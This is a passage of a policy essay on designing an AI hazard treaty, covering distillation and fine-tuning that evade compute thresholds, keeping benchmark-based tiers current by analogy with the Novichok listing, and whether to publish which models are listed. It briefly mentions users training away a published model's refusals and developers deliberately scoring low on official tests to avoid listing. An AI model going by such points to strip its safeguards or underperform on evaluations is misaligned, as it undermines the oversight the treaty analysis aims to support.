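Developers can reduce training compute by distilling an existing model instead of waiting for better methods. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and took 3 percent as much compute to train. That 33-fold reduction equals more than three years of progress if better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year. DistilBERT was very small by today's standards, so the same ratio may not hold for a large model.

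High scores also don't prove that a student model has all of its teacher's abilities. The student learns from a particular set of answers, so it may match its teacher on similar questions but do much worse on unfamiliar ones. A treaty's laboratories could check this by giving both models new tasks from the restricted pool. However, a student needs only the listed ability to belong in a hazard tier. A model that learned only hacking from a stronger one would still be dangerous, even without the stronger model's other abilities.

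The developer of the student model often has no access to the teacher model's weights. Leading companies have reported large-scale copying of their models' abilities through ordinary access, so securing the weights isn't enough to protect those abilities.

The EU's counting rules leave out most of the compute that a student model benefits from when it is trained on a teacher model's output. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. The compute used to generate training text does count if the text isn't public, even if the developer discards some of it. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion parameters, trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, generates a trillion tokens of non-public text, and a student with 20 billion parameters is trained on it once. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, and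 training takes about six, so generation uses about 4 × 10^23 FLOP and training the student uses about 1.2 × 10^23. The student's counted total is therefore about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to train the teacher.

| What counts | Student's total |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| The same, plus generating the text | 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| The same, plus training the teacher | 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

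The middle row gives the figure under the EU's rules, which is about a twentieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the developer published the text, the top row would apply, because the Commission doesn't count compute used to generate public data. Its reason is practical: such data may be indistinguishable from everything else on the internet.

### Open models and how far behind they are

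Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models lagged the best closed models by about four months, and in July Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Scher and colleagues similarly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, though the next closest developer might take a couple of years.

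Open models can need a lot of compute even when the lag is short. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, four months of progress cuts it by only about half, so a developer that matched a 10^26 FLOP model four months later would still use well over 10^25 FLOP. But some open models are already below 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss-20b, used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the figure for DeepSeek-R1.

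The lag matters more because once a capable model is open, anyone can train it further with a small fraction of the compute used in its original training.

### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission's guidelines use training compute to indicate when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result. The indicative threshold is one third of the compute used to train the original model. It is relative because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

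A company whose modification is above the threshold has duties only for that modification, such as documenting the new training data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the law presumes the modified one is too, and the company must notify the European Commission and take on the safety duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold, and the guidelines say few modifications currently reach it.

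A threshold of a third of the original training compute is far too high for a capability tier. For DeepSeek-R1 it would be 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or more than five weeks on 1,000 H100s. Someone could probably make the model much better at breaking into networks with far less compute. The rule works well for the Commission's purpose, which was to spare small companies the paperwork.

The rule is also somewhat inconsistent with how the EU counts compute. When a developer builds on existing weights, the guidelines count the compute used to produce those weights toward the new model's total. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk, but the company normally isn't the modified model's provider because it added less than a third of the original compute. The guidelines also don't explain how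 to treat a model that several companies modify in turn, each adding a fifth of the original compute.

When a developer builds a new model from an existing model's weights, the compute used to train the existing model counts toward the new model's total. That compute is not counted if the developer distills the existing model instead. A treaty should treat the two methods alike because both can pass on the same dangerous ability.

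### Measuring the change in behaviour

A study for the EU's Joint Research Centre proposes looking at what a modification did to the model. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest measuring each version's levels in four domains of ability, the same four that Burden and colleagues use to decide whether a model is general-purpose. They then add up the differences:

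> d = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

If d is above a threshold, the modified model counts as new. Another possible measure is the largest single change. The table compares the two measures for an invented model that starts at level 3.0 in every domain.

| Version | Attention and search | Comprehension | Abstraction | Quantitative reasoning | Sum of changes | Largest change |
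|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General upgrade | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Trained for hacking | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Only the general upgrade counts as a new model if the threshold is 1.0 for the sum of the changes, and only the hacking model does if it is 0.5 for the largest change. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up. The sum makes sense for a law about general-purpose models, but a treaty on hazards should cover the hacking model.

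Their other method could be aimed at one subject. It gives both versions the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they agree, after allowing for the agreement that chance and accuracy would produce:

> similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two versions agree on 85 percent of virology questions and 60 percent would be expected, the similarity is 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63. A score of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than two unrelated models would show. A low score is of limited use to a treaty because it doesn't show whether the model gained or lost virology knowledge. Pacchiardi and colleagues also point out that a model could give the same answers as before up to some level of difficulty and suddenly succeed at the next. A danger tier needs to catch that change, but it would barely alter the score.

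Pacchiardi and colleagues set no thresholds, which they regard as a matter of policy. They also consider signs of change that are easier to measure, such as the compute, money or data used in a modification, but find that nobody has yet shown how well these predict behaviour. Fine-tuning methods differ a lot in efficiency, and removing an ability is much easier than adding one. Regulators would have to test the predictions by running experiments on the most popular methods. The researchers doubt that developers will soon be able to promise how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

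For a treaty, rerunning the hazard tests would be simpler. The behavioural measures could still help decide which of many modified models to test first.

### More computation at use

Letting a finished model reason for longer or try more often takes very little compute compared with training. A model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^18 FLOP to write 10 million tokens in one attempt at a break-in. A thousand such attempts use 4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1/2,500 of the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run.

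No rule about modified models would cover capability gains from better prompts, tools or repeated sampling. Pacchiardi and colleagues explicitly class these as changes around the model that leave the model itself unchanged. A treaty has to deal with them through its test budgets and its rules on retesting.

### Which remedies work

The most obvious remedy is to lower the compute line every year, but drafters would have to guess how fast. Suppose they divide it by 3 each year while efficiency improves 16-fold. After three years the line would be at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about 150 times too high to cover the hacking model. If they divide it by 6 each year, it would fall to 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines list eight unnamed models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, and all eight took more compute than that to train, including one that only generates images. The treaty would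 then require declarations for a very large number of small models, nearly all of them harmless. Erben and colleagues advise against using compute thresholds to track a fixed capability over time, because efficiency keeps improving.

Counting the teacher's compute would bring the student in the earlier example above the threshold. But read literally, the rule would also cover any small model trained on a few pages of a leading model's answers, or on internet text that such a model wrote. The rule would need to set a minimum amount of such text, and the student's developer may not know how much compute the teacher took. Compute is also not quite the right measure, since the teacher's abilities matter more.

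Under a rule of descent, any model that reuses a listed model's weights, or whose developer deliberately trained it on a large amount of that model's output, would be presumed to be in the same tier until a test showed otherwise. Suppose the threshold for a tier is solving half of a pool of hacking tasks, and a listed model solves 60 percent. A compressed copy of that model would stay listed without a test. A model a tenth of the size, trained on the listed model's output, would be removed from the tier if it solved 30 percent and the upper end of its estimated range was below half. A version of the listed model trained further on attack software would need a full test, because it might belong in a higher tier.

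Popular open models have too many modified versions for anyone to test them all. If a listed model is already public, listing a version that writes better contracts adds almost nothing to safety. The treaty could require tests only for versions that might be more dangerous than the original, such as those trained on hacking or virology data and those given more than a set amount of further training. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that platforms hosting large numbers of models have become influential intermediaries. Governments could require these platforms to record which model each upload was built from.

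Retesting after a substantial change would cover declared models that developers keep improving. The EU already has a similar rule for finished AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change can move a system into a stricter class, for example when a company puts it to a high-risk use. A treaty on capabilities would have to define a substantial change by the kind of training data as well as the amount of compute.

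| Route to the ability | Lower the compute line | Count the teacher's compute | Presume descendants are listed | Retest after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms and data | Works if drafters guess the rate | No effect | No effect | No effect on a new model |
| Distillation | Works for large students | Works if the developer admits it | Works if the developer admits it | No effect on a new model |
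| Further training of an open model | Little effect, if the parent's compute already counts | No effect | Works if somebody records the parent | Works for declared models |
| More computation at use | No effect | No effect | No effect | Works if new software also triggers a test |

The rule of descent is the best of these, because it covers two routes and doesn't depend on a forecast. Its weakness is that it relies on developers to be honest. As Ansari notes, there are no independent checks on distillation and fine-tuning, just as there are none on reported compute. Inspectors could compare a suspicious model's wrong answers with those of listed models. Close agreement would justify inspecting the training records, but it wouldn't prove copying, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

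Of these remedies, only a lower compute threshold would catch a small model that an independent team trained from scratch with better methods. Without one, the treaty would have to rely on public benchmark scores and on the rule that any model with a confirmed high result is listed.

### Once the weights are public

A model with 20 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 10 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming computer. If such a model reached a listed capability and somebody published the weights, putting it in the treaty's highest tier would change little. Nobody could find or recall all the copies, and users could train away the model's refusals at home.

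Listing can still give governments some time to prepare before that happens. When a closed model enters a tier, they learn that an open model with the same ability may be only four to seven months away. The 90-day procedure suggested earlier for disputed results would use up three of those months, so governments should warn software companies and network operators as soon as a model enters a tier provisionally. Several months is enough to fix many of the flaws that such a model could exploit. Defences against biological weapons take much longer to build, so governments would have to rely more on controlling what a model can't supply, such as synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment.

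## Keeping the list up to date

A model's tier is meaningful only while the tests used to assign it still measure a danger. AI tests can go out of date in months, so treaty members need a way to change the list without renegotiating the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a procedure, and its members have used it once to change the schedules, the treaty's lists of chemicals.

### How the chemical schedules change

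Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a slow procedure for amending the treaty's articles and a quicker one for changing most of its annexes. Amending an article requires a special conference, which at least a third of the members must support holding. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment and none against it, so a single hostile government can block it. Every country that voted for the amendment must also ratify it.

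Changes to the schedules always go through the quicker procedure. Any member may send a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to work out its consequences. The 41-member Executive Council must recommend adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal. Members then have 90 days to object, and if nobody does, the recommendation stands.

A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference, the yearly meeting of all members. If the Conference fails to reach consensus, it can decide by a two-thirds vote. An approved change normally takes effect, without ratification, 180 days after the Director-General notifies members. Even without an objection, these steps can take almost a year (90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days).

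### Adding the Novichok agents

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to have them listed. They feared exposing their intelligence sources and drawing other countries' attention to a new class of weapon.

In March 2018, someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. At the end of June, a woman in a nearby town sprayed her wrists with a Novichok from a discarded perfume bottle and died nine days later. Russia had called in April for the OPCW's secretariat to draft a change to the schedules, but only a member can formally propose one, and none did until October (Kelle, 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*).

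The dates below come mainly from two decisions of the OPCW's Conference, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) and *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). The date of the objections is from the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), and the last two dates are from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

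| Date | Event | Days since the first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The US, Canada and the Netherlands propose two families of Novichoks | 0 |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes five groups of chemicals | 44 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the joint proposal | 90 |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council rejects the Russian proposal | 132 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second | 175 |
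| 24 September 2019 | Russia submits a version without its fifth group | 343 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies members | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The new entries take effect | 600 |

The main dispute was over Russia's fifth group, which the Director-General had evaluated as inconsistent with the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia had submitted its five groups as a package, so the Council rejected them all. After the objections, Russia offered to merge the two proposals, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. Russia dropped the fifth group in September, but the Conference did not meet until late November. It then adopted both proposals in a few seconds, to applause, according to CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). Without an objection, the joint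 proposal could have taken effect around October 2019. The objections therefore delayed it by about eight months, much less than the years in which governments knew about Novichoks and proposed nothing.

The proposals also differed in how broadly they described the chemicals. Kelle estimates that the joint proposal's two families cover about 300 billion possible molecules or more. Russia's version of the same families covered seven molecules. Russia complained that the broad entries might include substances of fairly low toxicity, but narrow entries are easier to evade. In August 2020, less than three months after the change, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was on no schedule. It combined features of two of the new entries and apparently belonged to a family that Costanzi and Koblentz had urged members to add that April.

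The general purpose criterion banned all these agents as weapons before they were listed, so the slow procedure delayed declarations and inspections but not the ban itself. An AI treaty without a similar clause would have no rule that applied to a dangerous model not yet on its list.

### How long AI tests last

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning the top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the best models from each other.

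The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4, in an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Corrections could hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points, but errors on that scale would matter in a treaty. If two fifths of a test's official answers were wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would score 60 percent and miss a threshold of 70 percent.

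Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games described earlier, rose even faster. The best score was 0.5 percent when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, and 62.7 percent in early September on the harness that ARC Prize considers comparable. The rise took about as long as the chemical treaty's 180-day wait between notification and entry into force. If a government had proposed a tier based on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, and the proposal had moved as fast as the Novichok amendment, the tier would take effect around March 2027, six months after the test was saturated.

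Neither benchmark measures a hazard, and tests of laboratory work may stay useful much longer. The best result on the British practice network is 6 complete attacks in 10 runs, so that test can still measure some improvement. But treaty drafters should not expect a test to stay useful for as long as an entry for sarin.

### What a saturated test does to a tier

Hobbhahn and colleagues would call a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models are within 1 percentage point of its maximum score. The regulator could lower that maximum if some of the answers in its answer key are wrong. The definition suits long tests better than short ones. On a test with 43 problems, each problem is worth about 2.3 percentage points, so each of the three models would have to solve every problem.

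A tier can still work after models saturate its test. Suppose a treaty lists models that solve at least half of a set of hacking tasks, because a model that can do so is dangerous. When the best models solve all the tasks, the test still places every dangerous model above the threshold. But it can no longer support a higher tier, because a model that can only solve the tasks gets the same score as one that could also shut down a power grid.

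A saturated test causes much more trouble for a tier meant to cover only the most advanced models, because the leading models tie and a single task may decide which of them is listed. Saturation also causes trouble if the test measured the danger only indirectly. A tier based on the quick biology tests that Anthropic's models mostly passed would have filled with models whose danger was unknown.

### Replacing the test without moving the line

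The simplest protection is to describe the danger in the treaty and put the tests in a technical annex. The treaty's articles would name the hazard, the people the model helps, the scale of harm and the duties. The annex would contain the tasks, the harness, the budget and the score that counts as evidence. The weapons definition suggested earlier mentions no test, so it could stay in force even if laboratories replaced every task.

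The division is open to abuse, because a change of score can look technical but have large effects. Raising the threshold from 50 to 70 percent might remove half the models from the list. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the quicker procedure only for administrative or technical matters, and excludes certain provisions from it, including the part of the verification annex on challenge inspections. An AI treaty could similarly exclude from the quicker procedure any annex change that alters the harm covered or the duties imposed.

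Someone then has to keep the annex current. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that a multidisciplinary expert group could help with the six-monthly updates they recommend for the EU. On that schedule, Article XV's time limits mean the experts could propose their third set of tests before the first took effect. Even six-monthly updates might be too slow for a test like ARC-AGI-3, on which the best model's score rose from almost zero to well over half between one review and the next. The experts would need harder tests in reserve and permission to use them early.

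A new test also needs a cutoff score that marks the same level of capability as the old one. The experts can find it by giving both tests to the same reference models. In this invented example, the old cutoff is 50 percent.

| Reference model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 34 percent | 9 percent |
| B | 46 percent | 18 percent |
| C | 56 percent | 28 percent |
| D | 95 percent | 71 percent |

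A score of 50 on the old test is four tenths of the way from model B's score to model C's. The same point between their scores on the new test is 22 percent, so the new line goes there. Model D, which had nearly reached the top of the old test, has room to improve on the new one.

Linking an old test to a new one works only if both measure the same ability and some models get middling scores on both. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored close to zero, so nobody could have linked it to an older test. By the time models do well enough on the new test, they may have saturated the old one. A replacement should therefore include some easier tasks, and both tests should be in use for at least one cycle. If the models used to link the tests had trained on the old test's answers, their old scores would overstate their ability. The cutoff on the new test would then be too low, and too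 many models would be listed.

Small errors also add up. If each link is off by about 3 points at random, ten links over five years would typically leave the line off by about 9 points (3 × √10), or by 30 points if the errors were all in the same direction. Linking each test to the original reference models would limit the drift, as long as the secretariat had kept their weights and those models could still solve some of the tasks.

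Tiers could instead move automatically, for example by always covering the ten highest-scoring models. Governments would not have to argue over each new threshold, and the number of inspections would stay manageable. But the threshold would rise as models improved, so a company could get its older models delisted by releasing better ones.

### Taking models off the list

Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that models will lose their status when the threshold rises, which fits the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities. The chemical treaty provides little precedent for removing entries. Its schedules did not change from 1997 until 2020, and the 2020 change only added entries.

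There is a good case for relaxing a tier when defences improve. Inspectors who check the developer of a model whose attacks no longer work have less time for more dangerous models. Duties such as guarding a company's weights also lose much of their purpose once anyone can download an equally capable model.

On the other hand, defences improve unevenly. A bank may install a fix within days while a hospital in a poorer country runs the old software for years, and the treaty would cover both. A weapon also remains dangerous after knowledge of it spreads. Chemists have known about sarin since 1938, and it is still in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. If models were removed from the list once they became common, a developer could get its model removed by publishing the weights.

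The treaty can account for better defences without raising the threshold whenever more capable models appear. Suppose the threshold is 50 percent, and a model completes 60 percent of attacks on a practice network in 2027. By 2029 many better models exist, but the threshold is still 50 percent. The laboratories rebuild the network with the defences that ordinary organisations have by then, and test the old model again.

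| What happened to defences by 2029 | Old model's score on the rebuilt network | Line based on current danger | Line that follows the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| They improved a lot | 15 percent | Removed | Removed |
| They hardly changed | 58 percent | Still listed | Removed |

A threshold based on danger is preferable because, as the bottom row shows, the old model can still do nearly as much damage as before. The laboratories should model the network on weakly defended organisations in several countries. Otherwise, governments would be measuring only the safety of the best-protected organisations. For biological weapons, a government would have to show that vaccines, surveillance or controls on DNA synthesis had reduced the harm an attacker could do.

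When a model becomes common, the treaty should keep it on the list but change the duties attached to it, much as Schedule 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets lighter duties for chemicals made in bulk. Once a model's weights are public, guarding them is pointless, so a treaty could drop that duty and keep the duties to declare the model and to test versions trained further on dangerous material.

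### Who decides

Fast revision is politically difficult because a committee that can move the line every six months could extend inspections to models that a government did not agree to open when it ratified the treaty. The chemical procedure is slow partly because any member can force a decision by the whole Conference. Deciding this way gave the 2019 result unusual authority, because Russia, which Britain had accused of the Salisbury attack, joined the consensus. Russia would probably have given less weight to a vote by experts.

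Slow revision is also a problem, because an outdated list affects who is inspected in ways nobody chose. The treaty could limit the experts' power by letting them replace a test on their own only if the reference models stay in the same tiers. Such a change could take effect after 60 days unless, say, a tenth of the members objected. In the chemical treaty one objection is enough, and the same rule here would let any government stall every new test.

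A revision that moved a reference model into another tier would go to the members themselves, at a special session within two months rather than at the next yearly meeting. In an emergency, the experts could add a test at once, but it would lapse after six months unless members confirmed it. This is a stronger check than the EU has on delegated acts, which take effect unless the Parliament or the member governments block them. Members should also choose the experts from several regions, bar developers' staff from voting and require written reasons for each change.

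New entries should cover whatever already exists on the day of notification. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would not have to declare its former Novichok research centre at Shikhany if it finished demolishing the site before June 2020, when the new listing took effect. An AI developer given the same 180 days' warning could publish a model's weights before the duty to protect them took effect.

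## Whether to publish which models are listed

Treaty members need to know which models are on the list, but they could keep the entries secret from everyone else. One argument for secrecy is that the top tier would contain the strongest models, so people would read it as a ranking. Companies could advertise their place in it, and governments could cite it as proof of national strength. A developer that saw a competitor's model listed might rush its next model and cut corners on safety.

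Publishing the list would give companies the most reason to seek a top-tier listing if the tiers measured general capability, because the list would then rank their models. A weapons tier would be less attractive, since few companies want customers to know that their product could help someone make a nerve agent.

### Prestige and clear lines

*Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige* (O'Neill, 2006) proposes that a country has prestige when members of a group generally believe it has some desirable quality, and that this gives it perceived power in the group. Prestige is most useful to a country seeking support from others who prefer to join the side that most are joining.

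The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* explains why a nuclear bomb brings more prestige than, say, better schools. A country has a good reputation if others think it is accomplished, but it has prestige only if each of them also believes that the others think so. A clear public line makes that belief much easier to form. A bomb is either nuclear or not, whereas literacy can rise by any amount without crossing a line. Countries have also gained prestige from aircraft carriers, supersonic airliners and space programmes, some of which had little practical benefit.

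Publishing the tiers would officially separate models that are nearly identical. If the upper tier started at solving 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, a model that solved 51 percent would be in it and one that solved 49 percent would not.

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, argues that France built the bomb mainly to restore its standing as a great power, more than out of fear. France started secret weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956, which is usually given as the reason France decided not to rely on the United States. West Germany, Italy and Sweden faced much the same Soviet threat and built no bomb.

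Sagan concedes that security explains most other cases, and *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation* argues that security concerns also lie behind the politics and norms he emphasises. If AI is similar, a government that speeds up after seeing a rival's model listed will usually do so out of fear. Hiding the list would then help only if the government couldn't learn about the model some other way, but companies publicise most of their models.

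A public list could also embarrass states that have no models on it. Barnhart (2013) finds that states that have recently suffered a public humiliation are more likely to spend on prestige, and that a dominant state will match the spending of a rival close to it in influence. Her cases are the European scramble for African colonies and the Cold War nuclear arms race. A list with nine American models and no Chinese ones, or the reverse, might prompt similar spending.

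The nuclear comparison is weaker in other respects. Physics determines what counts as a nuclear explosion, but a committee would set the threshold for a tier and might revise it every six months. Prestige would also fade quickly if open models matched a listed one within months. But companies sell AI models, so a high tier could bring them revenue as well as status. The comparison therefore probably overstates the effect on governments and may understate the effect on companies.

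### How rivals might respond

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, use a mathematical model to ask whether states take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Two states race to use a dangerous new technology. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that it will avoid a disaster if it wins. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level, so safety slows it down. If the two states' performances are *a* and *b*, then

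> chance that the first state wins = e^(m × a) / (e^(m × a) + e^(m × b))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster is worth 0 to both sides. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth something between 0 and 1, and it is worth less the more hostile the states are.

In an invented example, the leader has a capability of 2.0 and chooses full safety, the follower has a capability of 1.5, and losing safely is worth 0.2. The table shows what the follower gets from full safety and from a safety level of 0.4, assuming the leader doesn't react.

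| How decisive a lead is | Follower's safety level | Follower's chance of winning | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly (m = 1) | 1 | 38 percent | 0.50 |
| Slightly (m = 1) | 0.4 | 52 percent | 0.30 |
| Very (m = 10) | 1 | 1 percent | 0.21 |
| Very (m = 10) | 0.4 | 73 percent | 0.35 |

The follower gains from cutting safety only when a small lead is very decisive. If it were 1.5 behind, giving up safety altogether would add only 1 to its performance, so it still couldn't catch up.

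Publishing capabilities can make a race safer if the states turn out to be far apart, but more dangerous if they turn out to be close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk is lower when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when even a small lead is very likely to decide who wins. *Racing to the precipice*, an earlier model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI, finds that information about capabilities increases the danger. But it assumes that the best performer always wins, so even the smallest lead decides the race.

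A list of tiers would reveal less than is assumed in either model. Two governments with AI models in the top tier would know that both had passed the threshold for that tier, but not how far apart they were. If each assumed the other was close behind, the list could encourage a race that exact scores would have discouraged.

Governments will also act on what they believe about the AI race, and companies try to influence those beliefs. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn that both an actual race and talk of one could encourage developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely. A public count of each country's top-tier models would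 give lobbyists a new ranking of countries to cite.

### What happened in 2026

OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level is the obvious case to examine. The label led to delays and limits on access, so if it served as advertising, it had substantial drawbacks. But OpenAI also told customers in the announcement that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor, and the model's record scores on ARC-AGI-3 came out the same month. Any change in OpenAI's sales or in investors' enthusiasm could have come from these abilities rather than the label.

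The effect on rivals is just as hard to isolate. Developers rarely publish their training schedules, and they had other reasons to change their plans, such as the EU's new enforcement powers and the White House accord. A competitor that sped up may have been responding to what Astra could do, which it would have learned without any danger level. The Astra case therefore can't establish whether danger levels start races.

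A better test would be a case where a developer raised the danger level it had assigned to a model that was already on sale and had not changed. If orders rose or a rival released a model earlier than planned in the following weeks, the label would be more likely to be the cause.

Press coverage of ordinary benchmarks gives some reason for concern about publishing the list. Many outlets compared Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with an earlier model's score from a different harness, and they would probably treat published tiers as a measure of progress too.

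### When developers would rather score low

Listing also brings inspections, security work and limits on release, which give developers a reason to stay off the list. Williams and Freund say Anthropic's old safety policy had the same effect. Their account is more direct evidence than anything in the Astra case, though it concerns only one company.

Hobbhahn and colleagues count on concern for reputation to deter developers from scoring low, but this works only if customers see the scores. If the treaty kept all results confidential, a developer could do badly on the official test without hurting its reputation and advertise its results on other benchmarks. Developers would therefore be less tempted to score high and more tempted to score low.

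A developer will want its model listed if the listing brings in more profit than the duties cost. Suppose the duties cost $50 million and a public listing in the top tier would bring in $80 million of profit. The developer gains $30 million if the listing is public but loses $50 million if it is secret.

| Case | Likely incentive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General scale, public list, light duties | Score high | Customers read the tier as a mark of quality |
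| General scale, public list, long delays to release | Score low | The company can advertise with other benchmarks |
| Weapons tier | Score low | Very few legitimate customers want the ability |
| Cyber tier | Either | Security companies may pay for the ability, but the duties could limit sales |
| Secret military model | Score low, unless the government wants to deter rivals | Listing brings inspectors and no customers |

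The duties also limit how much companies exaggerate their models' capabilities. A company that got a model into the top tier by training it on the test questions would still have to admit inspectors and protect the model's weights. If the top tier carried only a duty to declare, companies would have little to lose by exaggerating.

Companies can also seek prestige from having dangerous models without a treaty. O'Neill notes that a party can sometimes demonstrate an ability better by not using it, and a developer may benefit in this way by announcing that it is withholding a model because the model is too dangerous. Keeping the list secret would not prevent such announcements.

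### Why publish at all

If the list were secret, the public would have to trust governments to enforce the treaty against their own leading companies. A public list would let voters and journalists ask why inspectors had not visited a listed model's developer, or why an obviously capable model was missing. Hospitals and power companies could check whether a product was listed for cyberattack capability before connecting it to their systems. Governments outside the treaty would get a warning they might not receive privately.

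Members could build much of their trust in one another through confidential notices, but a public line could also support a norm against crossing it. The Institute for Advanced Study essay argues that the clear boundary that gives nuclear weapons their prestige also supports the taboo against using them, because it gives both sides in a war an obvious place to stop. By contrast, the norm against bombing civilians was strong when the Second World War began but soon broke down. If a treaty forbade developers to publish the weights of models in the upper cyber tier, a public list would make any violation obvious.

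The main security objection to publishing the list is that thieves could use it to choose which weights to steal. They would learn very little from the listing of a famous commercial model, but much more from that of a model nobody outside the company knew existed, or of an obscure biology model whose general scores did not show its value. The location of the weights would be more useful to a thief than the model's name, and the public does not need to know the location.

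### What the chemical treaty keeps confidential

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes its schedules public but protects the information members declare. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the organisation to require only the minimum information it needs to do its work on time and efficiently. Under the text as published by the Federation of American Scientists, the organisation may release confidential information only through procedures its members have approved, and only as far as the treaty's needs require.

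OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) gives two main factors for judging how sensitive an item is: the damage its disclosure could do and the advantage disclosure could give a particular person or country. By these standards, the name of a model already on sale is barely sensitive, the exact prompts that brought out a dangerous ability are very sensitive, and the location of the weights is at least as sensitive as the prompts.

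Confidentiality does not excuse a country from inspection. The *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows a country to point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection, but the country must still show that it is complying.

### Four ways to limit the race

A treaty could copy this arrangement by publishing its criteria and keeping the entries confidential, so that developers could work out in advance whether their models were likely to be listed. Hobbhahn and colleagues similarly recommend detailed public instructions if companies are to assess their own models, but would let the regulator keep some test questions hidden. The secretariat could also publish totals, as the OPCW does for declared chemicals, though a total of one would identify the model in a country with a single leading developer. Entries might also leak,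 and readers could be more likely to mistake a leaked list for a ranking than an official list that explained its limits.

Delayed publication would make an entry less prestigious, since a developer would gain little from advertising that its model was in the top tier nine months ago. By then, open models might have similar abilities, so thieves would gain less. But the public warning would also come too late, so the secretariat would have to alert software companies and network operators privately.

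The treaty could instead publish whether a developer has met its duties, without revealing its tier. Sagan describes how the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, helped to shift prestige from membership of the "nuclear club" to membership of the treaty. Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and had given them up by June 1996. Many of its officials argued that this would improve the country's standing, at a time when the newest states seeking the bomb were ones such as North Korea and Iraq. Economic pressure also strongly influenced the decision, so publishing compliance can't be expected to change behaviour on its own. The published wording would have to be the same for every tier, or readers could infer the tier from the duties listed.

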